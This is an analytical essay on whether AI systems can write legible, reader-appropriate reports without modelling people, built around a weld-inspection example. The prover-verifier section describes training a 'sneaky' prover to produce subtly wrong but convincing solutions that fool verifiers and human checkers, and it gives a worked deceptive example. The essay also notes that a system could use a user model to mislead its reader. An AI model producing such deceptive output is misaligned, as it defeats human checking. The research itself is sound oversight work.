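Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people can't just ask for the answers they need and leave the understanding to others, because without understanding they can't work out what to ask. The plant engineer is in the same position. A formal proof that the weld will fail within 600 cycles wouldn't help the engineer discover the bracket, and an engineer who doesn't suspect the bracket won't ask for a proof about it.

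### Who can read, trust and check formal output

Formal output is extremely checkable by a program. Almost anyone can run the program, though they may need a large computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores. The Riemann proof is checkable in this sense but not very legible, meaning that a person with limited time would struggle to check it.

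People who can't check the proof still have good reason to trust it, because many others have checked it with different tools. How far they can trust the result also depends on how well the formal statement was reviewed. Experts had thoroughly reviewed that of the Riemann hypothesis. For most papers in EconCSLib, AI agents have done nearly all the reviewing, so readers have less reason to be confident that the theorem proved in Lean is the intended one.

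People mostly cannot read formal output. A specialist who knows both Lean and number theory can read the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians need even the statement translated, and nobody yet has a complete explanation of the proof.

Few questions outside mathematics and software can be stated fully enough for formal proof to apply. A computer program is itself written in a formal language, so a proof can cover exactly what it does. For a cracked weld, Lean could check only that if the crack starts at a certain depth, grows according to a certain law and the stress never exceeds a certain level, the crack will not go through the wall within 450 cycles. The depth comes from a scan, the growth law from experiments on samples of steel, and the stress from a guess about how the plant will run in winter. The kernel would accept all three as assumptions, even if they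 were badly wrong. To state in Lean the manager's question of whether it is safe to keep running until spring, someone would first have to decide what "safe" means.

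## Can readability be learned from a reader that is not human?

A proof assistant is a kind of reader, and systems that learn to pass its checks write proofs that few people can follow. This may be partly because it can check a proof however long or tangled it is, so training doesn't reward clear writing. Training with a weaker machine reader, which makes mistakes when the text is hard to follow, might reward it. A domain-restricted system could then learn to write for people without a person, or a model of one, taking part in its training.

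### Rewarding only correct answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Neither reward depended on how easy the reasoning was to read. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages of its original training data.

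A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's model o3 as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient private language, since it repeats a word, and thinks o3's style drifted because nothing in its training kept it close to human writing. Another commenter compares such raw reasoning to their own notes. If drift is the cause, a small reward for readability should fix the problem with few drawbacks. If the text is more like compressed notes, making it readable will probably make it longer or reduce accuracy.

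DeepSeek's developers fixed the problem in two ways in the next model, DeepSeek-R1. First, they had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model used these samples to rewrite more, which people then checked. A fresh copy of the original model learned from thousands of such examples before its training on right answers. Second, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which a program computes by counting words. When they tested this reward on a smaller model, it kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. This result fits the drift explanation, at least for language mixing.

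The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero. R1 did worse on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%), but better on coding. The two models' training differed in too many ways for these gaps to show how readability affected performance.

The human examples also taught the model more than how to write clearly. For some of the later training data, the developers asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and reasoning that starts with who the users are and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. They preferred first-person reasoning because users find it more engaging, though they acknowledge that it may lead users to trust the model too much. A domain-restricted system trained on such examples to make it readable would acquire some of the knowledge of people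 that its designers had tried to keep out.

### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to get readable solutions by using a small language model as the reader. They built on a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which a "prover" writes solutions and a weaker "verifier" judges them. Their definition of checkability has two parts. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for solution z to problem x.

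- Completeness: for every problem x, the helpful prover writes a correct solution z, and v(x, z) = 1.
- Soundness: if a solution z is wrong, then v(x, z) = 0, whichever prover of the same type wrote it.

A verifier that accepted everything would pass the first test whenever the prover was right but fail the second, and one that rejected everything would do the reverse. Neural networks and people can't pass either test perfectly, so the researchers looked for a prover that was usually right and a verifier that was hard to fool with limited effort.

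Both players were models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which is old by current standards. The verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. They played on grade-school word problems with known answers, in rounds:

1. A new verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It studies equal numbers of each, written by the original model and by the provers of earlier rounds.
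2. A new prover, which starts again from the original model, learns to write for this verifier. Its instructions give it one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.
3. Its solutions join the next verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

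Sneaky solutions from the first rounds often contained several obvious mistakes, but the mistakes in later rounds were subtler. In one problem, Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint and share the cost equally. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky prover's solution explains each step carefully but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, which leads to four gallons and $100 each. The correct figure is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each.

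The form of the reward mattered. In one version, solutions that didn't suit their role, such as incorrect ones from the helpful prover, got a fixed low reward, and the rest were scored on how convincing they were. The two roles then seemed to develop different styles, so the verifier could do well by recognizing the style instead of looking for errors. In the version that worked better, any solution less convincing than the average for its problem got a flat penalty, whichever role had produced it. By the last round, a small classifier could hardly tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by their style.

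### The human checkers

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to give correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

The researchers then collected almost 16,000 judgements from 75 paid checkers on solutions from different provers. Half the solutions were wrong, and checkers had at most 45 seconds for each, without scratch paper or a calculator. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that checkers made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions optimized only for correctness as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most need to catch mistakes.

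With the game, the checkers became more accurate and faster from one round to the next. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics that people wrote. The helpful prover was also much better at the problems than the original model, but it was right only about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the prover trained on correctness alone, a gap called the legibility tax. OpenAI says the helpful prover kept half of the improvement in accuracy, which implies that the original model started at around 40%.

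The figures may overstate the tax, because the prover couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having a second model do the writing, as Kim and Lee later did. Kirchner and colleagues could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to decide when.

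The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker because it comes from a pilot study in which 10 checkers had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. They were less accurate on sneaky solutions from later rounds, perhaps because the errors were better hidden or because the checkers were getting tired. The pilot also included provers that had no roles and were rewarded only for convincing the verifier. Their solutions became no easier for people to judge. If that result holds up, writing for a weak verifier isn't enough, and the game also needs a sneaky prover to make the verifier harder to fool.

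### Limited capacity or human knowledge?

One explanation for the main result is that people in a hurry and small language models have similar limits. Both lose track of long arguments and miss errors when a single step contains too much, so both can check a solution more easily when it is written in short, ordered steps. In that case, much of readability depends on the reader's limited capacity rather than human psychology, and a domain-restricted system could learn it from any reader of about the right ability.

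The other explanation is that the prover and the verifier had both already learned how people write. They were trained on a vast amount of human text, then given a little extra training on mathematics, including proofs and derivations by people. Human-looking solutions may have been easier for the verifier to judge, and the prover could already produce them.

The experiments with verifiers of other sizes favour the first explanation. Training went much the same way with verifiers from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. When it was only a ten-thousandth of the size, the prover produced nonsense. For example, when asked for the age of a girl's father, it repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "some useful notations" and then answered that he had paid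 385 dollars. All these verifiers came from models that had learned from human writing, so learning from human writing can't explain why their results differed. Kirchner and colleagues caution that they hadn't tuned the training for every size.

Other details favour the second. The prover's instructions told it to help a user learn grade-school mathematics and to maximize the user's understanding. A small penalty also discouraged it from moving too far from the original model's writing, which people could already follow. The correctness-only prover became unreadable despite the same penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain the result. But the game's best solutions were only about as legible as the original model's, and every round started again from that model. The game may therefore have preserved a readable style the prover already had while improving its mathematics. Learning such a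 style from nothing could be much harder. Training went similarly with models that had no extra training on mathematics, but those models had still learned from ordinary human text.

R1-Zero, o3 and the correctness-only prover all had access to a great deal of human writing, but their output still became hard to read, so knowledge of human writing isn't enough to keep output readable. However, none of these experiments shows that a system can produce readable output without that knowledge.

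Limited capacity is the more plausible explanation for the checkers' task of quickly deciding whether some arithmetic was right, but it is much less plausible for misreadings. Suppose the weld system learned to write for a small verifier that judged whether its forecasts were correct. If 600 cycles was the right central estimate, the report would pass the verifier, and the manager could still take the figure for a safe allowance. Managers make that mistake because of what they expect a number in a report to mean, and a reader without those expectations wouldn't make it.

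### A test that would separate them

To find out how much a verifier's limited capacity contributes to readability, researchers would need a prover and a verifier that had learned nothing from human writing. A program could generate as many problems as they needed in an artificial notation, such as finding a route through a network of pipes or deriving a conclusion from a set of rules. Both models would learn only from these problems. The researchers would then train three provers: one on correctness only, one against a small verifier, and one against a verifier of its own size.

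One fixed dictionary would replace each symbol with a word in all three provers' solutions to the same problems. People would then judge the solutions under a time limit, with half of the solutions wrong. If limited capacity is what matters, people should do best on the solutions written for the small verifier. If the earlier result depended on human knowledge, the small verifier should do better on those solutions but people shouldn't.

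A second pair of models, trained on human text, could play the game on the same problems to show how much that training adds. Suppose people's accuracy rose from 60% to 80% with this pair and from 60% to 75% with the pair not trained on human text. Limited capacity would then be enough to produce about three quarters of the improvement.

A negative result would be hard to interpret if the models trained from scratch never became good at the game, so the researchers would first have to confirm that their verifiers were getting harder to fool. People would also have designed the notation and the dictionary, so both would contain some knowledge of people. Repeating the test with several notations, some deliberately awkward, would show how much this mattered. Keeping an ordinary prover and replacing only the verifier would take less compute, but the prover would still have human knowledge, so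 a positive result would show only that the verifier can do without it.

Developers have other reasons to study how well weak models can follow the reasoning of strong ones. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that models increasingly work with each other's reasoning, for instance when one monitors another or a small model learns from a larger one.

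### Teaching a learner whose workings are unknown

A system could also find out what its actual readers misunderstand by testing them. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) analyzes what this can achieve when the teacher knows almost nothing about the learner. In this setting, the learner must learn a rule that sorts items into two classes. The teacher knows the rule but can only show the learner correctly labeled items.

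A teacher who doesn't know how the learner works and can't test it may have to show it every example. In a small version of the paper's example, each item has three measurements. The items (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1) are good, and their negatives are bad. The learner looks at only one measurement and puts its boundary somewhere between the good and bad examples it has seen. If the teacher knows that the learner looks at the second measurement, two examples are enough: (2, 1, 3) and its negative, which lie closest to zero on that measurement. A teacher who doesn't know this might leave out (2, 1, 3). The other good items have at least 2 in second place, so the learner could put its boundary at 1.5 and wrongly reject the missing item. The same argument applies to every item, so the teacher has to show all six. With 1,000 measurements, not knowing which one the learner uses raises the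 number of examples needed from 2 to 2,000.

Quizzes largely solve this problem. After each batch of examples, the teacher tests the learner on the items and notes the mistakes. An item gains weight each time the learner gets it wrong, and the heavier it is, the more likely it is to become one of the next examples. If a fully informed teacher would need t examples, there are m items, and the learner could hold any of N rules, then the average number of examples that this method needs for a success probability of at least 1 − δ is at most

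(1 + t × log₂ 2m) × ln(N/δ).

For a million items, a million possible rules, t = 2 and a 90% chance of success, this comes to about 690 examples. A teacher who couldn't test the learner might have to show all million items.

However, the teacher may need about 42 rounds in this case, and it quizzes the learner on all one million items in each round, for a total of about 42 million questions. The paper concludes that the method suits machines better than people. It also proves that a teacher that knows nothing about the learner can't avoid asking many questions. The learner might be wrong about only one item, and it could be any of them, so the teacher has to teach or ask about each one.

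A machine can learn from a small fraction of the available examples if they are well chosen. In one experiment in *Teaching a black-box learner*, a standard classifier learned almost as much from 19 well-chosen points as from the full set of 4,000. Another classifier needed 4,445 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits.

Other researchers have also used tests this way. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher and a learner that describe the same items by different features. The teacher sets "exams" to estimate what the learner has learned so far, and the learner then improves faster than it would without a teacher choosing its examples. The teacher does know the learner's algorithm, though, so the learner is only partly a black box. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the idea to learning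 from demonstrations. The teacher tests the learner at regular intervals, then demonstrates something the learner still does much worse than the teacher.

Testing can therefore replace a good deal of advance knowledge about a reader. Suppose an engineer reads "cracks" and concludes that there is no corrosion. The inspection system could discover and correct this mistake without understanding what people infer from omissions, by asking the engineer whether the vessel is corroded and comparing the answer with its own findings.

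But the system must first identify corrosion as something to ask about. Without information about which mistakes are likely, it would have to ask about everything in the report, and few engineers would tolerate that. General knowledge of readers, or a list of questions from the system's designers, would make the quiz short enough to use. The theory also assumes that the learner never forgets an example and that the teacher can mark every answer, but people do forget, and some questions, such as whether four months counts as "imminent", have no established correct answer.

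The engineer's answers would also give the system a user model, since they show what the engineer tends to get wrong. The system could use this model to mislead the engineer. But the model would be small, and the system's developers could read it and could delete it after each inspection, which is much harder to do with what a language model has learned about people from its training text.

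## Does knowing the reader improve the level of detail and prevent misreadings?

An inspection system that quizzes an engineer ends up with a user model, but it is unclear how much this would improve its reports. People are a useful test case because nearly all of them know a great deal about other people, yet many still explain things badly.

### Why people misjudge what others know

*Asymmetric information and the curse of knowledge* describes a 1990 experiment by Newton in which students chose songs from a list of 25 well-known ones and tapped out the rhythms while other students tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognize half of the songs, but listeners recognized 3 out of 120. Presumably the tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine the taps without it.

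People who know something can't fully ignore it when they predict what less-informed people will think, which economists call the "curse of knowledge". In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) gave 51 business students reports on eight companies and asked them to estimate each company's 1980 earnings. Other students read the same reports with the true figure filled in, and had to guess the first group's average estimate. They earned a dollar for each guess within 10%, but their guesses were still biased towards the true figure. Feedback after every guess made no difference. Students who hadn't seen the true figure could guess the average without this bias.

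Camerer and colleagues describe the bias with a simple formula:

predicted estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × other person's actual estimate.

If w is 0, there is no bias, and if w is 1, people assume that others know everything they know. Suppose an engineer knows that the weld has an 8% chance of cracking through before spring, while a manager who has read only "about 600 cycles" thinks there is no chance of it. If w is 0.5, the engineer will expect the manager to put the chance at 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 0% = 4%. The engineer will underestimate how badly the manager has misread the report, and may see less need for a warning.

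This is indirect evidence, since the students made forecasts and didn't have to explain anything. A machine also needn't have the same bias. The planner that Chakraborti and colleagues designed keeps its own model of a task separate from its estimate of the person's model, so its own model doesn't automatically affect the estimate. The estimate can still be wrong for other reasons.

Tutors should have an advantage over the tappers, because they can talk to the person they are trying to understand. Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, had 11 biology or nursing undergraduates teach 22 eighth graders about blood circulation. Twice in each session, the pupil drew the path of blood through the body, while the tutor drew what they thought the pupil believed. Because of equipment failures, the results cover only 15 pairs. Pupils left out 46% of 38 pieces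 of correct knowledge. Tutors spotted 63% of these gaps, but only 7% of the wrong ideas that pupils expressed.

Jeong and colleagues also compared the drawings with seven common mental models of the circulation, such as the mistaken idea that blood flows in a single loop. Tutors identified the pupil's model 53% of the time overall, 82% of the time when the model was correct and 15% when it was incorrect. These figures imply that pupils had the correct model in about 57% of cases, so a tutor who assumed that every pupil had understood would have been right slightly more often than the real tutors.

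The same researchers reported a similar pattern in a longer study in 2004 (Chi, Siler and Jeong). Nückles and Renkl later used the 2004 study's method with 22 pairs of tutors and students. They treat it as established that tutors often misjudge what a student understands. The 1997 tutors were novices, but experts have similar trouble. *Diagnosis and repair?* (Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues) reports that people who give medical advice online generally don't notice where a layperson's understanding is wrong. When they do notice, they tend to state the correct fact without explaining the layperson's mistake.

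The tutors were much better at spotting missing knowledge than false beliefs. This is a problem for the weld report because its most dangerous misreadings are false beliefs. A manager who mistakes 600 cycles for a safe allowance won't feel or look confused.

### Why tutoring works anyway

Tutoring is nevertheless very effective. *Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) cites earlier research in which the average tutored student did 0.4 to 2.3 standard deviations better than the average classroom student. The tutors' level of training made no significant difference.

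There is surprisingly little evidence that tutors' explanations are responsible for what students learn. Chi and colleagues describe a study of two experienced physics tutors who responded to the same kind of error in different ways, using as many as eight tactics for a single rule. Their explanations had no clear connection with what students learned, but students were more likely to learn a rule if they made a mistake and realized it. A closer analysis of one student's sessions found that he or she lost only two of seven misconceptions. On one problem, the student showed confusion six times, and the tutor ignored it five times.

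Chi and colleagues then ran an experiment in which tutors held back their explanations and feedback and instead prompted students to say more. Students learned just as much. Chi and colleagues think this was because the students did more of the work themselves, partly by reading more of the text.

Prompts may also help tutors find out what students believe. Jeong and colleagues had each tutor teach one student however they liked and a second student using only prompts that contained no information about the subject. Tutors spotted 13% of wrong ideas when they used prompts and none when they taught freely. But only 5 pairs in the free condition produced usable data, and prompting always came second, so practice might explain the difference.

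A system could ask such questions without knowing much about people, because the same few prompts work for any subject. But the manager's situation is less favourable than that of the students, who had come to learn and had a text to study. The manager has to decide about a shutdown and may reasonably expect to understand the report without much effort.

Accurate knowledge of a reader seems to help an explainer. Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2008) studied experts who advised laypeople by computer and concluded that underestimating what a learner knows does as much harm as overestimating it. In a similar experiment with 80 pairs, computer experts who received information about a layperson's knowledge adapted their advice to that person, and the advice became more effective. Human explainers apparently have more trouble getting this information than using it, although the medical advisers had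 trouble with both.

### Writing for different levels of education

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to test tailoring on a much larger scale. GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions three times each, for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Adults then read one explanation at a time, without knowing its intended reader, and chose the level it suited. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority's choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. People judged most explanations suitable for high school.

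For comparison, the researchers searched the web for explanations of 40 questions at each level. They took the simplest from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the middle ones from blogs and pages for general readers, and the most advanced from research papers. These 120 explanations matched the intended level 79% of the time.

The gap probably exaggerates how badly GPT-4 did. Joshi and colleagues call the people who collected the web explanations "lay" because they weren't experts in the subjects, but they were the researchers who had defined the three levels. Picking a text already written for children is also easier than writing one. GPT-4 was told to leave out ornamental words because it tended to add phrases like "playing in the park" for the youngest level, but such phrases might have helped people recognize the intended level. This version of GPT-4 is also old by current standards,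 dating from June 2023.

In a second experiment, adults with different levels of education said whether an explanation introduced a concept that was new to them and whether it connected with something they already knew. An explanation that did both counted as informative. This time the researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that people had already placed at the intended level, but participants still found the web explanations about 20% more informative in relative terms. For people with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4's graduate-level explanation was informative for only 19% of questions, so an explanation can evidently seem right for physicists without containing anything new to them.

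GPT-4 sometimes wrote explanations for high-school or graduate readers that people judged suitable for elementary school. The questions in these cases tended to resemble those on the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Joshi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had learned to answer such questions simply, and did so even when its instructions specified an advanced reader.

Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom AI*, got much better results with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. They trained six versions of it, for readers from the first two grades of school up to college. Their training data came from other language models and from formulas:

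1. Several language models wrote questions on 54 school subjects.
2. Another model answered each question in 54 ways, with instructions that combined six grade levels and nine limits on sentence length.
3. Seven standard readability formulas, which use measures such as sentence length, syllables per word and lists of easy words, estimated the grade level of every answer. A voting rule combined their estimates.
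4. Each version of GPT-4o-mini learned from the answers that the formulas had assigned to its level.

No pupils took part. As measured by the formulas, the trained versions hit the intended level 36 percentage points more often than a model that had only received instructions. Oh and colleagues then gave 108 adults, mostly university students, sets of six answers and asked them to match each answer to a different level. They put about 88% of pairs of answers in the intended order (Kendall's tau = 0.76).

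The two studies measured different things. People can put six answers in order when they see them side by side, even if all six are too hard for children. On average, GPT-4's explanations in *ELI-WHY* were also in the right order, with reading-ease scores falling from 54 to 46 to 35 as the intended level rose. But the scores for all three levels overlapped heavily, mostly between high school and college. The 36-point improvement in Oh and colleagues' study shows that they also moved the answers closer to specific grades, at least as the formulas define them.

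Readability formulas contain a few pages of general knowledge about people, such as which words children find easy, but nothing about any particular person. The designer of a domain-restricted system could safely include one, which would help with sentences and vocabulary but much less with ideas. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are too difficult for young children in any wording. One participant gave a clear answer the lowest mark for comprehensibility because it was about a layer of an operating system, which small children wouldn't understand.

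A formula also can't detect a misreading. "The weld will last about 600 cycles" would get an excellent score because its words are short and common, even though the manager may misread it.

### Does more theory of mind help?

Attributing beliefs to a reader might catch such mistakes where readability formulas can't. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of strengthening this ability in language models. One prompt told the model to think ahead about how a situation might develop and reflect on it, and another told it to take the other person's perspective. The other two trained the model further, either on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The researchers applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and all but reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. The methods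 improved both models' scores on standard theory-of-mind tests, in which a model reads a story and answers questions about what the characters believe.

The improvement didn't carry over to practical work. In simulated conversations about mathematics, physics and moral questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.2% before and at most 83.4% afterwards. Llama's overall accuracy fell slightly with every method. Neither model improved significantly at document editing or coding.

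The methods helped more with emotional support. On one test of counselling conversations, the two prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but statistically significant gain. Further training had mixed effects on Llama, and reinforcement learning significantly lowered its scores for ethical conduct. Gong and colleagues had 100 people discuss a personal problem with several versions of one of the models and rank the replies. The participants showed no significant preference for the strengthened versions.

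GPT-4o and Llama had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so the experiment measured the value of additional social knowledge. It doesn't show that technical work can be done without theory of mind. Gong and colleagues suggest that the models may already have been good enough for most tasks. Measuring how much worse models do without social knowledge would require a model with much less of it and the same technical ability.

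The technical tests also measured only whether the work was correct, so a model could calculate the weld's remaining life perfectly and get full marks even if the manager misread the answer. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether more theory of mind would prevent misreadings.

### Letting the reader ask

Many early expert systems, programs that gave advice based on rules from human specialists, explained their conclusions with an edited list of the steps behind them. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) notes that these lists helped developers find errors but were of limited value to most users. In *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, Moore and Swartout (1989) proposed that a system should instead give an explanation, see how the user reacts and explain further if necessary. Their system recorded the goal of each explanation, the method used to achieve it and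 the assumptions made about the user.

Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, describe a program that advised people on improving their code. It recommended replacing one command with another because the new command works for any "generalized variable". The program had no evidence that the user knew this term, but it assumed that they did and recorded the assumption. When the user typed "Huh?", the program found the assumption in its records and explained the term by comparing it with a simpler kind of variable. When the user typed "Huh?" again, the program gave examples instead.

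If the program's user model had wrongly listed the term as familiar, the program would have found no assumption. It would have looked for another way to explain the whole recommendation and, if it had none, shown the user a menu of questions. A false entry in a user model can therefore do more harm than a missing one, which is a point in favour of systems that record little about their readers.

Moore and Paris based the approach on conversations between people. They found that experts rarely start with a detailed or correct model of the person they are advising, and rely on follow-up questions to make up for it. Their program could also work without an accurate model of the particular user, but it still needed some general knowledge of readers. Its designers had given it several ways to explain a concept and a rule to try examples when a definition failed.

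For the weld report, this approach would handle unfamiliar terms well. A manager who doesn't know what a pressure cycle is can ask, and so can an engineer who wants to know which loads the system assumed. But readers who don't realize they have misunderstood won't ask. If the system asked "Do you understand?", a manager who mistook 600 cycles for a safe allowance would say yes, because the question only asks people to judge their own understanding, as Chi and colleagues point out.

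### Layers, templates and familiar rules

Another option is to write one report in layers and let readers choose how far to read. The top layer might contain the recommended shutdown date and the risk of waiting, the next one the flaw and its probable cause, and the last one the full calculation. The system then doesn't have to guess whether its reader is an engineer or a manager, but somebody still has to decide what goes in the top layer. If the top layer gives the 600 cycles and the next layer gives the 8% risk, a manager who reads only the top layer will miss the correction.

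A fixed template can prevent this by requiring specific information. The inspection form could have a box labelled "Do not run beyond", which the system fills in based on the level of risk the company accepts. Suppose the company accepts a 1% chance that the weld will crack through. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a central estimate of 600 cycles and an 8% chance of failure by cycle 450 imply a limit of about 350 cycles, or a little over two months. The box would show 350, and the manager wouldn't need to know what a central estimate is. A second box could list every type of defect the system looked for, so the engineer wouldn't infer that there is no corrosion.

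Designers can word a template to prevent the misreadings they foresee, but the template can't adjust when a reader still misunderstands it. It therefore works best when readers can also ask follow-up questions about anything they notice is confusing.

Designers could also make the system follow a rule that people find easy to predict. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a social media feed of political posts, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Without any description of the algorithm, participants had to predict which of two new posts it would rank higher. Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions:

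- Available: the idea behind it comes to mind easily.
- Compact: people can think of it as a single idea.
- Aligned: the algorithm applies the idea in the way people would.

Participants predicted an algorithm best when it met all three conditions, and did little better than chance when it failed one or more. The algorithm's internal complexity mattered much less. Participants could predict some algorithms that used large language models, but not some that only counted certain words.

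The inspection system could follow the rule "recommend a shutdown if the chance of cracking through before the next inspection is above 1%". A manager who knew this rule would realize that no recommendation means a low risk, and wouldn't assume that the vessel has no cracks. The calculation behind the 1% could be as complicated as necessary. However, the rule describes only how the system behaves, so the engineer wouldn't learn about the bracket from it. Whether a rule is compact also depends on the audience. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a rule based on American hate-speech law, which a specialist might understand as a single idea but anyone else might find complicated.

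### Asking what the reader will do

None of these methods reveals what the manager believes. The system could find out by asking at the end of its report, "When do you plan to repair the weld?" If the manager answers "at cycle 590", the solver can calculate the chance that the weld will crack through before then, which is about 46% on the same assumptions as before. The system can then report this figure and ask the manager to confirm the date. It doesn't need the manager's reasons for choosing cycle 590, because it only has to compare the plan with a calculation.

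This quiz is much shorter than one on the whole report because it covers only the decision that matters. It won't reveal misunderstandings that don't affect the decision, but those are less urgent. It works less well for the engineer, who might state the plan as "repair the weld" without mentioning the bracket. The system would then have to ask how the engineer would repair it, and understand the answer.

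The table compares the methods on four possible misunderstandings. The last is the manager's false belief that somebody replaced the faulty part last year. The entries are judgements about the imagined case, not experimental results.

| Method | Doesn't know what a "cycle" is | Takes 600 cycles for a safe allowance | Takes "cracks" to mean no corrosion | Thinks the part is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
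| Follow-up questions | Yes, if the reader asks | No | No | Only if the reader disputes the finding |
| Layered report | Yes, if a lower layer defines it | Only if the risk is in the top layer | Only if the top layer lists all defects | Only if the reader looks up the part's age |
| Fixed template | Yes, if it includes a definition | Yes | Yes, for defects the system can detect | Only if it has a box for the part's age |
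| Familiar rule | No | Partly, if the reader knows the risk limit | No | No |
| Asking for the reader's plan | Rarely | Yes | Only if it affects the plan | Partly: the plan may look wrong, but not why |
| Accurate user model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A template handles the first three mistakes nearly as well as a user model does, because many readers would make them and designers can anticipate them. The fourth is specific to one manager, and designers can't provide a box for every possible false belief. If the manager replies that no repair is necessary, the system can show that the risk is high, but it can't tell whether the manager is thinking of a different part, has misread the report or distrusts it. To find out, it would have to ask why and interpret the reply, or pass the question to a person who can.

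## Can a system follow instructions and write clearly without social knowledge?

A manager's instructions, like their replies, are hard to interpret for a system that knows little about people. People leave out of their instructions whatever they take for granted, and a human colleague can fill it in because the colleague shares most of those assumptions. Without that shared background, a system could write a clear and accurate report that isn't what the manager wanted.

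### What "flag anything serious" leaves out

Suppose the manager tells the inspection system to "flag anything serious". Before it can act on this, the system has to settle at least seven details:

- What counts as "anything". The manager means cracks and corrosion, and probably a jammed safety valve, but not peeling paint.
- What kind of harm matters. An injury is worse than a lost day of production, and few managers would think they had to say so.
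- How likely the harm must be.
- How soon it must be. A crack that will take 40 years to go through the wall can wait.
- How sure the system must be that a flaw exists, since a faint signal in a scan may only be noise.
- Whether to repeat old news. The manager doesn't want a daily warning about a flaw that the plant is going to repair on Friday.
- What "flag" means. A leak may justify a phone call at three in the morning, but a crack with four months to go doesn't.

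Technical knowledge helps with some of these but can't settle them. The likelihood of harm is an example. If a closer look at a weld costs c, a failure would cost L and the chance of failure is p, the closer look is worthwhile when p × L > c, or p > c/L. If c is £2,000 and L is £1 million, the system should flag every weld with a chance of failure above 0.2%. If the system counts only lost production and puts L at £50,000, it will flag only welds above 4%, and the manager won't hear about one with a 1% chance of failing. Fracture mechanics gives the system p, but L depends on how people value injuries and lost production.

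In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant describe the specification problem, which is how to specify the behaviour people want, and only that behaviour, when a task is complicated. People who write down an exact objective for a machine usually leave out something they care about, which is one reason researchers have moved towards vaguer, higher-level instructions that leave the machine to work out exactly what to do. Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how a machine could do that without modelling people. If it can't, then people, or other systems that don't model people, have to turn every useful task into an exact one. Even a system that could prove theorems or build objects atom by atom would leave people to work out how to use it to make the future better.

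### Every detail is information about people

Shah put the objection more strongly in a reply to the essay. An AI system could do an enormous number of things, and people want very few of them. Each bit of information about what they want halves the number of possibilities. If each of the seven details above has four plausible settings, the manager's request has 4⁷ = 16,384 possible meanings, and the system needs 14 bits to find the right one. With only 10 bits, 16 meanings remain.

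Shah expected the most useful systems to be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most information about what people want. A system with enough of this information understands people well, even if its designers never gave it an explicit human model, so it still poses the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. Withholding the information would limit how useful the system could be.

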